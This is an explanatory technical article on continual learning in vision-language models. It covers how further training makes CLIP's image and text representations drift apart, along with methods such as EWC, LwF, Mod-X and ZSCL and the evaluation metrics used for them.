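# Continual learning in vision-language models: how image and text representations drift apart, and why methods for contrastive encoders do not transfer to generative multimodal models

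## Background: sequential training, contrastive encoders and generative multimodal models

Continual learning is the training of one model on a sequence of tasks or datasets, usually without full access to the earlier ones. It has become a practical concern for vision-language models, neural networks that process images and text together. Developers train such a model once, at great expense, on very large collections of images and text. Its users may later need it to do something it does badly, such as telling aircraft types apart or reading a particular kind of document. Retraining from the start with the new data included is costly, and often impossible for outsiders because the original data are private. Training on the new data alone is cheap, but the model then tends to lose some of its earlier abilities. Researchers call this loss forgetting, and measure it as the drop in performance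 that later training causes on earlier tasks or original abilities.

Most of the models discussed here are either dual encoders or generative multimodal models. A dual encoder, such as OpenAI's CLIP, has one network for images and one for text, and compares their outputs. A generative multimodal model, such as LLaVA or Alibaba's Qwen-VL, is a language model that takes image features as input and generates an answer. Both kinds forget earlier tasks when trained on new ones, though not in the same way, and many of the methods for preventing this were developed for CLIP. Those methods adapt ideas from older research on small image classifiers, where forgetting is easiest to see.

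### Forgetting, stability and plasticity

A neural network stores what it has learned in one set of weights. Training on a new task adjusts those weights to reduce error on the new examples, regardless of the effect on old ones. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, trained a small network on twenty versions of the MNIST handwritten digits, each rotated by a different angle. When they shuffled all the data together, the network reached 83% accuracy after one pass and 89% after five. When they trained on the versions one after another, average accuracy at the end was 53% with one pass over each version and 43% with five. In sequential training, the extra passes lowered final accuracy, probably because they moved the weights further from values that worked for earlier tasks.

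Holding the weights still makes it hard for a model to learn new tasks. A model needs stability to keep old abilities and plasticity to acquire new ones, and more of one usually means less of the other. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, using a series of digit tasks that each scrambled the pixels in a different fixed way. With plain training, the network learned each new task but forgot the old ones. With an equal penalty on changes to every weight, it remembered the first task much better but could not learn the second properly. They still had reason to expect a better compromise, because a large network can reach the same performance with many different settings of its weights, so a setting that suits the new task probably lies close to one that suits the old.

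### CLIP: two encoders and a similarity matrix

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. The image encoder turns an image into a vector, and the text encoder does the same for a sentence. A linear map gives both vectors the same number of dimensions, and the model then scales each to length one in a single shared space. The dot product of two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

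Training works on batches of $N$ matching pairs. Let $u_i$ be the vector of image $i$ and $v_j$ the vector of text $j$. The similarity matrix contains the value $S_{ij} = u_i \cdot v_j$ for every image and every text in the batch, with the true pairs on its diagonal and $N^2 - N$ false pairs everywhere else. Each row then poses a multiple-choice problem (which of the $N$ texts belongs to this image?), and each column poses the same problem for a text. The contrastive loss averages the errors over rows and columns:

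$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s S_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s S_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{s S_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s S_{ji}}}\right]$$

The multiplier $s$, the inverse of the temperature, sets how sharply the model separates close scores. CLIP learns $s$ during training, capped at 100. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so the loss compared each true caption with 32,767 false ones.

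This loss depends only on the angles between images and texts. Rotating every image and text vector in the same way leaves the matrix unchanged, but rotating only the image vectors can change the whole matrix, even though the images keep the same positions relative to one another. Continued training can therefore harm CLIP through cross-modal drift, in which image and text representations of the same thing move out of alignment, while each encoder still works well on its own. Even small movements matter, because with $s$ at its cap, a lead of 0.03 in cosine similarity makes one text about twenty times as probable as its rival. Image and text vectors already occupy separate regions of the space before continued training, and the distance between these regions is known as the modality gap.

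To classify an image, CLIP needs only the names of the possible classes. It puts each name into a sentence such as "A photo of a {label}.", encodes the sentences, and picks the class whose sentence vector is most similar to the image vector. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy without using any of the 1.28 million training examples. Performance on a task without task-specific training is called zero-shot performance. The text encoder in effect produces a new classifier for each list of names, so changing the encoder for one subject also alters the classifiers for all others and can reduce their zero-shot accuracy.

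CLIP's zero-shot ability is uneven across tasks. Radford and colleagues reported weak results on satellite images, traffic signs and counting. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Preventing Zero-Shot Transfer Degradation in Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models* that CLIP scores below 60% on MNIST digits. A simple network trained on the digits does far better. Such gaps are the usual reason for training CLIP further. Researchers typically keep the comparison between an image and the class sentences, and apply an ordinary classification loss to the resulting scores.

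### LLaVA: an image encoder, a projector and a language model

Radford and colleagues at OpenAI first trained a model to predict an image's caption word by word, before adopting contrastive training. The model learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a baseline that predicted only which words occurred in the caption, regardless of order. Replacing the baseline's prediction objective with a contrastive loss made it another four times as efficient. Generative multimodal models also predict text word by word, but they are built from components that have already been trained separately.

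Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built LLaVA from CLIP's image encoder and Vicuna, an open language model. LLaVA does not use CLIP's text encoder. The image encoder $g$ takes an image $X_v$ and returns a grid of feature vectors, $Z_v = g(X_v)$. A module called the projector then converts these features into inputs for the language model. It multiplies them by a trainable matrix, $H_v = W Z_v$, which gives them the same dimension as the language model's word vectors. The language model takes these "visual tokens" together with the tokens of an instruction (a token is a word or part of a word) and generates its answer one token at a time. In the later LLaVA-1.5, the projector is a two-layer network instead of a single matrix, as *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes.

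For an answer of $L$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_L$, the next-token loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p_\theta\left(x_i \mid X_v, X_{\text{instruct}}, x_{<i}\right)$$

where $X_{\text{instruct}}$ is the instruction, $x_{<i}$ stands for the answer tokens before position $i$, and $\theta$ for the trainable weights. Only the answer counts towards the loss. There is no batch-wide comparison of images with texts, and so no similarity matrix.

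Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. In the first, they trained only the projector, on 595,000 captioned images. In the second, they trained the projector and the language model together on 158,000 instructions and answers, which GPT-4 and ChatGPT had written from captions and object positions without access to the images. The image encoder stayed frozen in both stages, so the projector and the language model are what connect images to text in LLaVA. Further training of the language model changes weights that also support its general language ability.

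The common way to extend a generative multimodal model is continual instruction tuning, which trains it on a sequence of datasets written as instructions and answers. *CoIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of eight such tasks, from science questions to locating objects in a picture, and found severe forgetting in LLaVA.

### The general methods

Replay mixes stored or generated examples of earlier data into new training. The simplest version adds the loss on the old examples to the loss on the new ones. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato instead used stored examples as a constraint. Before each update, their method computes the direction in which the new data would move the weights and checks whether that direction would raise the error on the stored examples of any earlier task. If so, it substitutes the nearest direction that would not. On twenty tasks made from CIFAR-100, a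 set of small photographs in 100 classes, increasing the memory from 200 to 5,120 examples raised final accuracy from 48.7% to 65.4%. Keeping old examples takes storage space and sometimes raises privacy problems. With CLIP, outsiders also cannot store examples from the training that gave the model its zero-shot ability, because OpenAI never released that data.

Regularisation adds a penalty or constraint that limits how far weights, features or outputs may change. Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which replaces the equal penalty that had blocked new learning with one that varies from weight to weight:

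$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{i}F_i\left(\theta_i-\theta_i^{*}\right)^2$$

Here $\theta_i^{*}$ is the value of weight $i$ at the end of the old task, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts against the new one. $F_i$, a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix, estimates the weight's importance as the average squared derivative of the log-probability of the model's outputs with respect to that weight. The penalty keeps weights that mattered to the old task close to their old values and lets the rest move more freely. Computing $F_i$ requires old data, but only once.

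EWC remains a standard baseline, but its reported scores call for some caution. Few papers describe how they compute $F_i$. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compared five versions. On a ten-class photograph benchmark split into five tasks, the exact computation gave 84.9% accuracy, the version probably most common in published implementations gave 83.4%, and training without EWC gave 69.5%. The best value of $\lambda$ differed by orders of magnitude between versions, so a study that copies $\lambda$ from another paper may greatly understate how well EWC can perform.

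Distillation trains a model to match the outputs of a reference model, the teacher. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, turned it into a method for continual learning (LwF) that needs no old data. They first ran the images of the new task through the old network and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the old classes. They then trained on the new labels while penalising any departure from the record:

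$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}-\lambda_o\sum_{i}y_o'^{(i)}\log\hat{y}_o'^{(i)}$$

In this formula $y_o'$ holds the recorded probabilities and $\hat{y}_o'$ the current ones, both after a softening step that raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Li and Hoiem set $T=2$, which turns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.75 and 0.25, so the less likely classes carry more weight in the match. (The full loss also includes a standard penalty on large weights.) The method's weakness, which Li and Hoiem acknowledged, is the choice of images. Photographs from the new task may be a poor sample of what the old task covered. The matching penalty protects the network's behaviour only where it has examples, which is a serious limitation for a model with abilities as broad as CLIP's.

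Adapters are small trainable modules added to a frozen model. An early design inserts narrow layers into each block of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. These layers are sometimes less than 1% of the model's size, but they slow it down because they must run in sequence with the other layers. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that they increased the language model GPT-2's running time by 20 to 30% on single short inputs.

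Their alternative, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, represents a weight change as the product of two small matrices. For a frozen matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the layer computes

$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and the rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. (A constant factor also scales the second term.) With $d=k=4096$ and $r=8$, training adjusts 65,536 numbers in place of 16.8 million. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original. After training, one can add $BA$ to $W_0$ and run the model at its old speed, or subtract it again and recover the original weights.

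Freezing $W_0$ alone does not prevent forgetting. If the same $A$ and $B$ are trained on one task after another, later training overwrites what the adapter learned from earlier tasks. Using a separate pair for each task avoids this, but the system then needs a router, a component that selects the adapter or expert for each input.

### Learning settings

What the model knows at test time determines whether it needs a router and how hard the routing is. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three settings. In task-incremental learning, the model always knows which task an input belongs to. In domain-incremental learning, the possible answers stay the same while the conditions change, as with driving in different kinds of weather. In class-incremental learning, new classes arrive over time, and the model must tell all of them apart without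 being told the task. For example, a model that learns cats and dogs first, then cows and horses, has to distinguish a cat from a cow in the class-incremental setting but not in the task-incremental one.

For CLIP, task-incremental and class-incremental evaluation differ in the list of class sentences. Zheng and colleagues compare an image only with the classes of its own task in the task-incremental setting, and with the classes of all tasks in the class-incremental setting, so the same weights can produce quite different scores. The distinction is less clear for generative models. *Continual Learning for Generative AI* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) defines evaluation without task labels, but the wording of an instruction may reveal the task. In CoIN, a request for bounding-box coordinates can only belong to the object-locating task, whereas five of the question-answering datasets share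 the same instruction.

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning for VLMs*, distinguish continual fine-tuning from continual pre-training. Continual fine-tuning trains a finished model on a series of fairly small, labelled datasets, often with most weights frozen. Continual pre-training updates the model's broad knowledge using much more data. They judged methods for continual pre-training to be at an early stage, and nearly all the research they reviewed concerned fine-tuning. Success on a dozen small datasets is therefore weak evidence that a method can keep a foundation model up to date for years.

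### Measuring what a model keeps

Researchers test the model on every task after each stage of training and compute all the standard metrics from the resulting table of accuracies. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Accuracy (%) | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| After task 1 | 90 | 62 | 58 |
| After task 2 | 80 | 92 | 50 |
| After task 3 | 72 | 85 | 88 |

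Zheng and colleagues defined three of the metrics for CLIP. Transfer measures how much zero-shot ability the model keeps, using only accuracies on tasks it has not yet been trained on. Once the sequence starts, task 2 has one such accuracy, 62, and task 3 has two, 58 and 50, which average 54. Transfer is the mean of the per-task figures, (62 + 54) / 2 = 58. The original model averaged 67.5 on these tasks, scoring 70 and 65, so training lowered its zero-shot accuracy by 9.5 points. Avg. is the mean of all nine accuracies below the first row, 75.2. Last is the mean of the bottom row, 81.7.

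Backward transfer comes from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato. It is the average change in accuracy on each task between the end of its own training and the end of the sequence, and negative values mean forgetting. With $R_{j,i}$ for the accuracy on task $i$ after training on task $j$, and $T$ now for the number of tasks,

$$\text{BWT}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i}-R_{i,i}\right)$$

Backward transfer excludes the last task because no other task follows it. Task 1 fell from 90 to 72 and task 2 from 92 to 85, so backward transfer is (−18 − 7) / 2 = −12.5.

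No single metric is enough. Last looks good at 81.7 even though the model lost 15 points on task 3 before training on it, and backward transfer does not count that loss. Backward transfer also leaves out accuracy before training, so it records a loss of 18 points on task 1 even though the model finished 12 points above that starting level.

Papers also define these metrics differently. Chen and colleagues divide by $T$ instead of $T-1$, which changes −12.5 to −8.3 and makes the same forgetting look milder. Guo and colleagues compute an "Avg" over only the tasks learned so far at each stage. This gives stage scores of 90, 86 and 81.7, with a mean of 85.9, more than ten points above the Avg. under Zheng and colleagues' definition for the same model.

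## 2022 to 2023: continued training moves CLIP's image and text representations apart

In 2022 researchers began to test how much of CLIP's original ability survives further training. In *Don't Stop Learning*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI's CLIP to name 80 kinds of everyday object. They made about 597,000 training images by cropping objects from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs in which a box marks each object. They then tested the model on the 80 objects, on zero-shot classification of 351 ImageNet classes, and on matching COCO photographs with their captions. Matching tests usually report recall at 1, the percentage of queries for which the correct match ranks first. In image-to-text matching, the query is an image and the model ranks texts, while text-to-image matching is the reverse.

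| Encoders trained | 80 objects (%) | Zero-shot ImageNet classes (%) | Image-to-text recall at 1 (%) | Text-to-image recall at 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 25.4 | 62.6 | 69.3 | 49.7 |
| Both | 74.2 | 44.2 | 32.5 | 25.5 |
| Image encoder only | 74.1 | 38.8 | 34.7 | 23.8 |
| Text encoder only | 64.9 | 56.4 | 61.3 | 41.2 |

Training both encoders nearly tripled accuracy on the 80 objects, but zero-shot accuracy fell by 18 points and image-to-text recall fell by more than half. When only the image encoder was trained, every class sentence kept its original vector, yet zero-shot accuracy still fell by 24 points. Either the image vectors had moved away from the texts that used to match them, or they had lost information about what the images contained, but it is impossible to tell which from these scores.

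Training only the text encoder did less harm, but the model also learned less. Ding and colleagues suggested that the training signal reaches only the words in the prompt and the 80 class names, although changes to the shared weights still disturb other words somewhat.

### Invented sentences and a frozen baseline

Ding and colleagues ruled out two standard remedies, EWC and the replay of stored images, because both need information from CLIP's original training. LwF doesn't need that information, but it works by preserving a model's probabilities for old classes, and CLIP never learned a fixed list of classes. Ding and colleagues instead applied LwF to the 80 new classes. Zero-shot accuracy ended at 58.8%, much higher than the 44.2% from plain training but still below the original model's accuracy.

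The paper's own method, VR-LwF, uses random text in place of the missing classes. For each batch it draws 100 sequences of ten random tokens from CLIP's vocabulary and treats each sequence as a class. The original model assigns every training image a probability for each sequence, and a penalty keeps the updated model's probabilities close to these. Random text can serve this purpose because CLIP depends only partly on word order. Shuffling the words of the COCO captions lowered the original model's image-to-text recall from 69.3% to 54.1%, which is still far above chance. VR-LwF reached 72.8% on the new objects and kept zero-shot accuracy at 62.0%. Using real captions instead of random text changed these figures by little more than a point.

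The method was less successful when the objects arrived in eight groups of ten. It kept zero-shot accuracy at 63.9%, slightly above the original model's, but protecting the old abilities made the new ones harder to learn. Accuracy on the objects averaged 58.0%, compared with 67.3% for a model trained on all of them together and 51.5% for plain sequential training.

A simpler way to protect CLIP is not to train it at all. Thengane, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *CLIP model is an Efficient Continual Learner*, tested the unmodified model on standard continual learning benchmarks. When ImageNet's 1,000 classes were introduced in ten steps, its final accuracy was 67.7%, compared with about 60% for the best of the trained methods they compared. On CIFAR-100, its final accuracy was 66.7% whether the classes came in 10, 20 or 50 steps, while the best of the trained methods fell from about 65% with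 10 steps to just under 60% with 50.

This comparison was unfair to the trained methods, which had learned from the benchmarks' own images without CLIP's 400 million image-text pairs. Thengane and colleagues also acknowledged that CLIP may have seen some of the test classes during its original training. Their baseline is still useful, because a method for training CLIP further has to beat the untrained model to be worth using. It also helps interpret class-incremental scores. The frozen model's accuracy averaged 75.5% over the ten ImageNet steps but ended at 67.7%, although its weights never changed. Choosing among 1,000 class names is harder than choosing among 100, so forgetting does not explain all of the drop in accuracy in this setting.

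However, a frozen model cannot improve on tasks it does poorly, and CLIP recognised only a quarter of the cropped COCO objects. Researchers next studied what goes wrong inside CLIP when training continues.

### A small CLIP trained on COCO, then on Flickr30K

Earlier studies had found that models trained with a contrastive loss on images alone forget little when their data arrive in sequence. CLIP also uses a contrastive loss, but it does forget. In *Continual Vision-Language Representation Learning with Off-Diagonal Information*, Ni, Wei and colleagues (2023) suspected that this forgetting was related to the link between CLIP's two encoders.

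They trained a small CLIP from scratch on COCO's captioned photographs to control what the model had seen. They then split Flickr30K, another collection of captioned photographs, at random into five parts and trained the model on each in turn, without access to COCO or the earlier parts. They used CLIP's ordinary contrastive loss throughout. For comparison, they trained a second model on COCO and Flickr30K together.

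Recall at 1 on COCO fell from 14.7% to 6.1% for image-to-text matching and from 10.6% to 4.7% for text-to-image. The jointly trained model scored 16.1% and 11.7%. Sequential training also did badly on the new data, Flickr30K, where image-to-text recall rose only from 16.9% to 20.6%, against 30.1% for joint training. The two collections are fairly similar, so unfamiliar images do not explain these results.

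### Two measurements of movement

Ni and colleagues passed the 5,000 COCO test images through the encoder after each phase of training and measured two kinds of change in the directions of their vectors. Write $u_a^{(t)}$ for the vector of image $a$ after phase $t$. For every pair of images, they computed how much the angle between the two had changed:

$$\left|\angle\left(u_a^{(t)},u_b^{(t)}\right)-\angle\left(u_a^{(t+1)},u_b^{(t+1)}\right)\right|$$

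For every single image, they computed how far its own vector had rotated:

$$\angle\left(u_a^{(t)},u_a^{(t+1)}\right)$$

The angles between images changed little. In each phase, more than 80% of pairs shifted by 10 degrees or less, and 74% did over the whole sequence. The image encoder's features also remained almost as useful for telling images apart, even though recall on COCO matching had fallen by more than half. When the researchers froze the encoder and trained a new linear classifier on its features, ImageNet accuracy was 30.1% before the Flickr30K phases and 28.1% after them.

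By contrast, the individual vectors rotated through large angles. The table shows the percentage of COCO test items whose vectors rotated by more than 30 degrees.

| Rotated by more than 30° (%) | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Part 5 | Whole sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 72.5 | 57.2 | 57.0 | 81.0 | 96.8 | 99.8 |
| Texts | 23.8 | 8.4 | 7.5 | 19.7 | 69.0 | 98.9 |

Text representations rotated less than image representations in every phase. In each of the first four phases, 74% to 83% of text representations rotated by 20 to 30 degrees. Over the whole sequence, nearly all of them rotated by more than 30 degrees, as image representations did, so the difference between the encoders is visible only within individual phases.

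Ni and colleagues used the term "intra-modal rotation" for the large movement of each encoder's vectors that only slightly changed the angles among them. They used "inter-modal deviation" for the mismatch between the two encoders' movements, which is a form of cross-modal drift.

### Why a shared rotation is harmless

Suppose that training rotates all image vectors by a matrix $A$ and all text vectors by a matrix $B$. The similarity between image $u$ and text $v$ becomes

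$$(Au)\cdot(Bv)=u^{\top}A^{\top}B\,v$$

If the two rotations are the same, $A^{\top}B$ is the identity matrix and the similarity is still $u \cdot v$, however large the rotation. If they differ, $A^{\top}B$ rotates the text embeddings relative to the image embeddings. As long as both encoders only rotate their embeddings, a match can break only if the rotations differ.

An example in a flat plane makes this concrete. Let images $a$ and $b$ lie at 0 and 20 degrees, and let their texts lie at the same angles. Training then rotates the images by 30 degrees and the texts by 15. The images are now at 30 and 50 degrees, and the texts at 15 and 35. Image $a$ is 15 degrees from its own text but only 5 degrees from the text of $b$, so it now matches the wrong one. With images as rows and texts as columns, the similarity matrix has changed as follows:

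$$\begin{pmatrix}1.000 & 0.940\\ 0.940 & 1.000\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}0.966 & 0.996\\ 0.819 & 0.966\end{pmatrix}$$

The two images are still 20 degrees apart, as are the two texts, so examining either encoder alone would reveal nothing wrong. Image $b$ still matches its own text because the texts lag behind the images in the direction that brings the text of $b$ closer to image $a$.

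In this example, an error occurs when the rotations differ by more than 10 degrees, half the distance between the two items. Items that lie close together are therefore mismatched first, which suggests that drift damages fine distinctions before coarse ones. In a real CLIP model, the modality gap separates the vectors of a matching pair from the start. Later methods such as *Mind the Gap* (2025) try to preserve this gap during training.

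Ni and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument, but it proves only that some pairs of rotations turn correct matches into wrong ones. In their extreme example, all of one encoder's vectors flip to the opposite side of the sphere. Whether the rotations in a trained CLIP cause wrong matches has to be measured.

The table of rotations is weaker evidence than it looks that image and text representations moved apart. Images and texts occupy separate regions of CLIP's embedding space (the modality gap), so a single rotation of the whole space could move images through a larger angle than texts without changing the distances between them. In the same way, when a globe turns, a city on the equator moves through a larger angle, seen from the centre, than a city near the pole, but the distances between cities stay the same.

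A third measurement, in an appendix, is more convincing. The researchers took pairs that the model had previously matched correctly and tracked the angle between each image's representation and its text's. Over the whole sequence, this angle changed by more than 5 degrees for 68% of pairs and by more than 10 degrees for 34%. A shared rotation cannot change this angle, so the two encoders had moved relative to each other.

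Unequal rotation may not fully explain the lost recall. Over the five phases, the angle between two image vectors changed by more than 10 degrees for about a quarter of pairs, and distortions of that size can also spoil a match between close neighbours. The small loss in the linear classifier test suggests that such distortion removed little information from the image vectors, but it doesn't show how much of the lost recall came from distortion rather than rotation.

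### Mod-X: preserving the similarity matrix

The contrastive loss aligns the encoders' image and text representations on the new pairs, but it has no term for the old ones. Ni and colleagues proposed Mod-X (Maintain off-diagonal information-matriX), which penalizes changes in the similarity matrix and needs no old data.

Before each phase, Mod-X saves a frozen copy of the model. During the phase, it passes every batch of new pairs through both the copy and the current model, which gives an old matrix $M^{t-1}$ and a current matrix $M^{t}$. It then checks each row of the old matrix. If the largest value is not on the diagonal, the old model matched that image to the wrong text, and Mod-X replaces the whole row with the corresponding row of the current matrix. The two rows are then identical, so the penalty has no effect on that image. For the remaining rows, the penalty is the Kullback-Leibler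 divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}=\sum_{i,j}M^{t-1}_{ij}\,\ln\frac{M^{t-1}_{ij}}{M^{t}_{ij}}$$

This formula needs rows of probabilities rather than raw cosines, so the similarities must first pass through the same exponential scaling as in the contrastive loss, a step that the published equations leave implicit. The total loss is

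$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mod-X}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

with $\alpha=20$ in the main experiments.

The method is named after the off-diagonal values, which record how the old model related each image to other images' texts. Suppose the old model gives a photograph of a spaniel a probability of 0.80 for its own caption, 0.15 for a caption about a terrier and 0.05 for one about a pizza. If training swaps the last two probabilities, the contrastive loss for that row stays the same, because it depends only on the 0.80, but the divergence rises from zero to 0.11. Mod-X preserves these relations on new data, which is meant to keep the two spaces aligned for old data as well.

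The image and text representations can still rotate, as long as they rotate together. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), by contrast, penalises changes to individual weights even when those changes don't disturb the alignment between images and text.

Recall at 1 after the five Flickr30K phases was as follows.

| Recall at 1 (%), image-to-text / text-to-image | COCO | Flickr30K |
|---|---|---|
| Before the Flickr30K phases | 14.7 / 10.6 | 16.9 / 12.0 |
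| Plain continued training | 6.2 / 4.7 | 20.6 / 16.1 |
| EWC | 6.1 / 4.5 | 22.2 / 17.0 |
| Mod-X | 14.5 / 10.1 | 27.9 / 20.2 |
| Joint training on both datasets | 16.1 / 11.7 | 30.1 / 22.5 |

For plain training on COCO, the paper gives 6.1% in its text and 6.2% in its tables. Mod-X kept nearly all of the recall on COCO and did much better on Flickr30K than plain training. The five parts came from one collection, so a model that forgets the first four also does worse on the Flickr30K test, which helps explain the gain on new data.

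EWC helped slightly on Flickr30K and not at all on COCO. The researchers also adapted LwF by replacing its classification loss with a contrastive one. They described its results as low but plotted them without giving exact figures. A replay method with 3,000 stored examples did slightly better than LwF but remained far behind Mod-X.

The angle measurements support the intended explanation. With Mod-X, the angle between an image and its own text changed by 5 degrees or less over the whole sequence for 88% of previously matched pairs, compared with 32% under plain training. The linear classifier result also improved, from 30.1% to 32.0%, so Mod-X had not simply stopped the image encoder from learning.

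The weight $\alpha$ controls the trade-off between stability and plasticity. At $\alpha=10$, image-to-text recall on COCO dropped to 11.6%. At $\alpha=30$ it stayed at 14.7%, but recall on Flickr30K was 25.5% instead of 27.9%. Adding a memory of 5,000 stored examples to Mod-X raised the two scores to 15.3% and 29.1%, within about a point of joint training, so the old data apparently provide information that the old model's outputs on new data do not.

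In 2024 Cui, Peng and colleagues objected in *Continual Vision-Language Retrieval via Dynamic Knowledge Rectification* that when Mod-X replaces the rows the old model got wrong, it discards useful knowledge along with the error. An old model may rank the correct caption second and still order the other captions sensibly. Their method raises the value for the true pair and rescales the others without changing their order. The objection matters most when new data are unlike the old, because the old model then gets more rows wrong and Mod-X preserves less of its knowledge.

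### From a small model to OpenAI's CLIP

These experiments used a small CLIP model initially trained on about 80,000 COCO images in batches of 280. It matched only 14.7% of COCO test images to a correct caption, while OpenAI's widely used ViT-B/32 model, trained on 400 million image-text pairs, matches 50.1%. The small model's training then continued on Flickr30K at the same high learning rate, which may explain part of the large rotations. A larger model trained further at a lower learning rate might drift less.

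Ni and colleagues checked this by training the OpenAI model on captioned product images from an online shopping dataset, again split at random into five parts. They used a learning rate 500 times lower than before. The table gives image-to-text recall at 1, and the text-to-image results follow the same pattern.

| Image-to-text recall at 1 (%) | Flickr30K | COCO | E-commerce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 77.7 | 50.1 | 11.3 |
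| Plain continued training, five parts | 63.4 | 36.8 | 16.6 |
| EWC, five parts | 64.0 | 37.7 | 16.2 |
| Mod-X, five parts | 73.1 | 47.1 | 20.1 |
| Ordinary training on all e-commerce data at once | 64.5 | 39.8 | 23.5 |

With plain training, the large model lost about a quarter of its recall on COCO, whereas the small model had lost more than half. Its image and text representations still drifted apart. The representations of more than 70% of COCO test images rotated by over 30 degrees, while those of most texts rotated by less than 30. The problem therefore also occurs in large models and at lower learning rates.

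Training on all the product data at once lowered COCO recall almost as much as training on it in parts, so the move to a different kind of data caused most of the damage to the old abilities. Mod-X reduced the drop in COCO recall to 3 points, but with it the model learned less about the products than it did from a single round of ordinary training.

Mod-X helped less in a much larger experiment on continual pre-training, in which the researchers trained a CLIP model from scratch on about ten million image-text pairs from the web, split randomly into ten parts. Image-to-text recall on COCO reached 17.4% with plain sequential training, 22.1% with Mod-X and 34.4% with joint training. Mod-X therefore closed only about a quarter of the gap between sequential and joint training, whereas it had closed most of it in the small experiment. One likely reason is that the penalty can only preserve alignment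 that the old model already has, and a model early in its training has little.

All these sequences split one dataset at random, so the data was similar in every phase. *CTP* (2023) introduced a harder test for continual pre-training, with more than a million pairs of product images and texts from nine industries, each treated as a separate task. In *C-CLIP* (2025), Liu, Zhu and colleagues described the uniform data as a limitation of Mod-X. They used Mod-X to train a pre-trained CLIP on Flickr30K, then measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. Mod-X improved caption matching on Flickr30K but reduced zero-shot accuracy, as did EWC and ZSCL, a 2023 method that distils from the original CLIP to protect zero-shot ability.

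## 2023: distillation from the original CLIP to protect zero-shot ability

Ding and colleagues had shown that training CLIP to name everyday objects lowers its zero-shot accuracy on other classes. Liu and colleagues call this loss zero-shot capability erosion, or zero-shot erosion for short. It can happen through cross-modal drift, or when things the original model kept apart end up with nearly the same vectors.

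Fine-tuning CLIP on a narrow dataset is likely to erode its zero-shot ability. The dataset's images and class names occupy a small part of CLIP's shared space, and the classification loss rearranges that part to separate the classes. All other images and texts pass through the same weights, so their vectors move too, and the loss has no term that penalizes the resulting damage.

### Eleven datasets from different domains

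Zheng and colleagues built a benchmark to measure this, Multi-domain Task Incremental Learning (MTIL), from 11 datasets with 1,201 classes in total: aircraft types, two sets of everyday objects, textures, satellite images, flowers, food, MNIST digits, pet breeds, cars and scenes. The model trains on them in alphabetical order, with 1,000 updates of 64 images per dataset. The datasets range from 1,020 training images (flowers) to 87,003 (scenes), so training uses each flower photograph about 63 times and leaves out some of the scene images. At test time, the model is told which dataset each image comes from.

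The original CLIP scores 69.4 on Transfer, which measures zero-shot ability on tasks the model has not yet trained on, and 65.3 on both Avg. and Last. Transfer is higher because it leaves out the first dataset, aircraft, on which CLIP reaches only 24.3%. Plain sequential training lowers Transfer to 44.6 and Avg. to 55.9. The worst case is cars, where zero-shot accuracy falls from 64.7% to an average of 20.5% over the nine stages before the model trains on them. Last, which is measured on the finished model, rises 12 points to 77.3 and so does not reveal the loss of zero-shot ability during training. In a second, random order of the datasets, Transfer falls from 65.4 to 46.6.

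### ZSCL: copying the original model on unrelated data

Zheng and colleagues' method, ZSCL, replaces CLIP's unavailable training data with a reference set made up of 100,000 unlabelled images drawn at random from ImageNet, and sentences from Conceptual Captions, a collection of captioned images from the web. The sentences do not describe the ImageNet images, but the method does not need matching pairs. For each image, it penalises the current model when its probability distribution over all the sentences differs from the original CLIP's.

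At each update, the current model learns from a batch of the new task in the ordinary way. The current model and a frozen copy of the original CLIP, the teacher, then both process a batch of reference images and texts. For one reference image, let $\bar p_j$ be the probability that the teacher gives to text $j$ out of $m$ texts, and $p_j$ the probability that the current model gives to it. The distillation loss for the image is

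$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}=-\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bar p_j\,\log p_j$$

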